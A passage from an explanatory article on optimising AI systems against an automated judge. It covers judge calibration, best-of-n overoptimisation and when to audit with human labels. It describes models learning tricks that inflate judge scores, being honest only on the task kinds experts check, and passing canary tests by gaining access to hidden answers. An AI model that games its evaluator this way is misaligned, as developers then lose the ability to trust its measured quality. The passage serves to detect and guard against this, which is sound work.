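The run's short length matters at least as much. It ended after 100 steps, before one full pass through the training problems and while accuracy was still rising. Meta-evaluation also worked well at first and collapsed only long after accuracy had levelled off, so the experiment can't show whether the judge would have kept working in a longer run.

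The task helped too, because the judge did worse on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a model for 50 steps only on problems it usually failed, the judge gave its solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Training hadn't caused this overestimate, since the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%. The judge had learned its adjustment on an easier mix of problems.

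Code caused similar trouble. Before any adjustment, only 74% of the programs that the judge rated more than 90% likely to be correct were actually correct. Refitting the adjustment on 100 labelled programs reduced the judge's average calibration error on code from 14 to 9 percentage points. All these results come from researchers testing their own judge, and each training result comes from a single run.

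### When to label again

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares training, selection and prompt rewriting as ways of optimising against a judge. The paper reports no new experiments with language models, but it includes a useful numerical example. A system has five possible outputs, and the judge greatly overrates two bad ones, which together make up 4% of what the system produces at first. With best-of-n selection, Wahi's numbers give these results:

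| Outputs to choose from | Judge's average score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Before selection, the judge's average score is almost exactly right, so the judge would have passed an ordinary calibration check. As it selects from more outputs, its score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at eight outputs. A developer who waited for the score to level off would stop far too late. If the judge instead overrates a bad output that is already common, quality falls from the start.

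Because the score doesn't show when training goes off course, a developer needs to label outputs on a schedule. Distance from the starting model is a reasonable basis for the schedule because measuring it requires no labels. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement-learning steps. The distance $d$, which is the square root of KL, therefore grew at an about even rate, so labelling at equal intervals of steps also spaces the labels about equally by distance. The results on hard problems and code suggest that new kinds of task need new labels immediately.

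A small distance doesn't guarantee safety. If the judge's error on any output lies within a range of width $W$, Wahi shows that the gap between score and true quality can't change by more than

$$W\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}.$$

For scores and true quality between 0 and 1, $W$ can be as large as 2. A KL of 0.5 then allows a change of 100 percentage points, and choosing the best of four outputs gives a larger KL than that. Limits on prompt edits offer even less protection, because a single line can change a system's behaviour completely.

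### Which outputs to label

The basic sample should be random, come from the system's current outputs, and cover every kind of task. If experts check only some kinds, a model may learn to be honest on those and use tricks on the rest.

A developer should also label some of the highest-scoring outputs, because further optimisation will make those more common. In Wahi's example, a random sample of 50 initial outputs has a 13% chance of containing neither of the overrated ones. But only the overrated outputs score above 0.9, so labelling a few top scorers would expose the problem. The developer should keep these extra labels out of the accuracy estimate.

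Wahi also recommends *canaries*, test cases whose reference answer is deliberately wrong. An honest system should fail them, so a pass may mean the system has gained access to hidden answers. A canary can't detect a persuasive wrong answer, and its result shouldn't count towards the system's accuracy.

### When the gap should stop training

A fixed limit on the gap between the judge's score and audited accuracy would be misleading, because a judge can be consistently strict or lenient from the start. Wahi suggests reporting the score, the true quality, and how much the gap has changed since the start.

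The smallest change worth acting on depends on the size of the audit. For the judge in the earlier example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 200 random labels measure the gap to within about ±6 percentage points. The change in the gap since an equally large audit before training has a margin of about ±8 points. A developer could therefore treat a widening of more than eight points as a warning and check it with a second sample, since repeated audits will sometimes raise false alarms. Detecting a change of three points would take about 1,500 labels per audit.

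By this standard, the 21-point increase in one of Zhou's runs would have stood out clearly, while the two-point variation in Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run would not. A much smaller audit could miss an increase like Zhou's.

A widening gap between the judge's score and audited accuracy doesn't always mean training should stop. On the curves Gao and colleagues measured, score and true reward diverge well before true reward peaks. If audited accuracy is still rising, the developer can recalibrate or replace the judge and continue. If the gap has widened while accuracy is flat or falling, they should stop and return to the version with the best audited accuracy. Going back is easy with selection, where they can choose from fewer outputs, and with prompts, where they can restore the earlier text. With training, they need a saved copy of the earlier model, because nobody can find and remove a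 learned trick by reading the trained model's parameters.

Products often combine prompt rewriting, output selection and training. A rewritten prompt can make a trick more common, selection can then favour it, and training on the selected outputs can make it permanent. Each stage may look acceptable when tested alone, so the audit should use outputs from the complete system.
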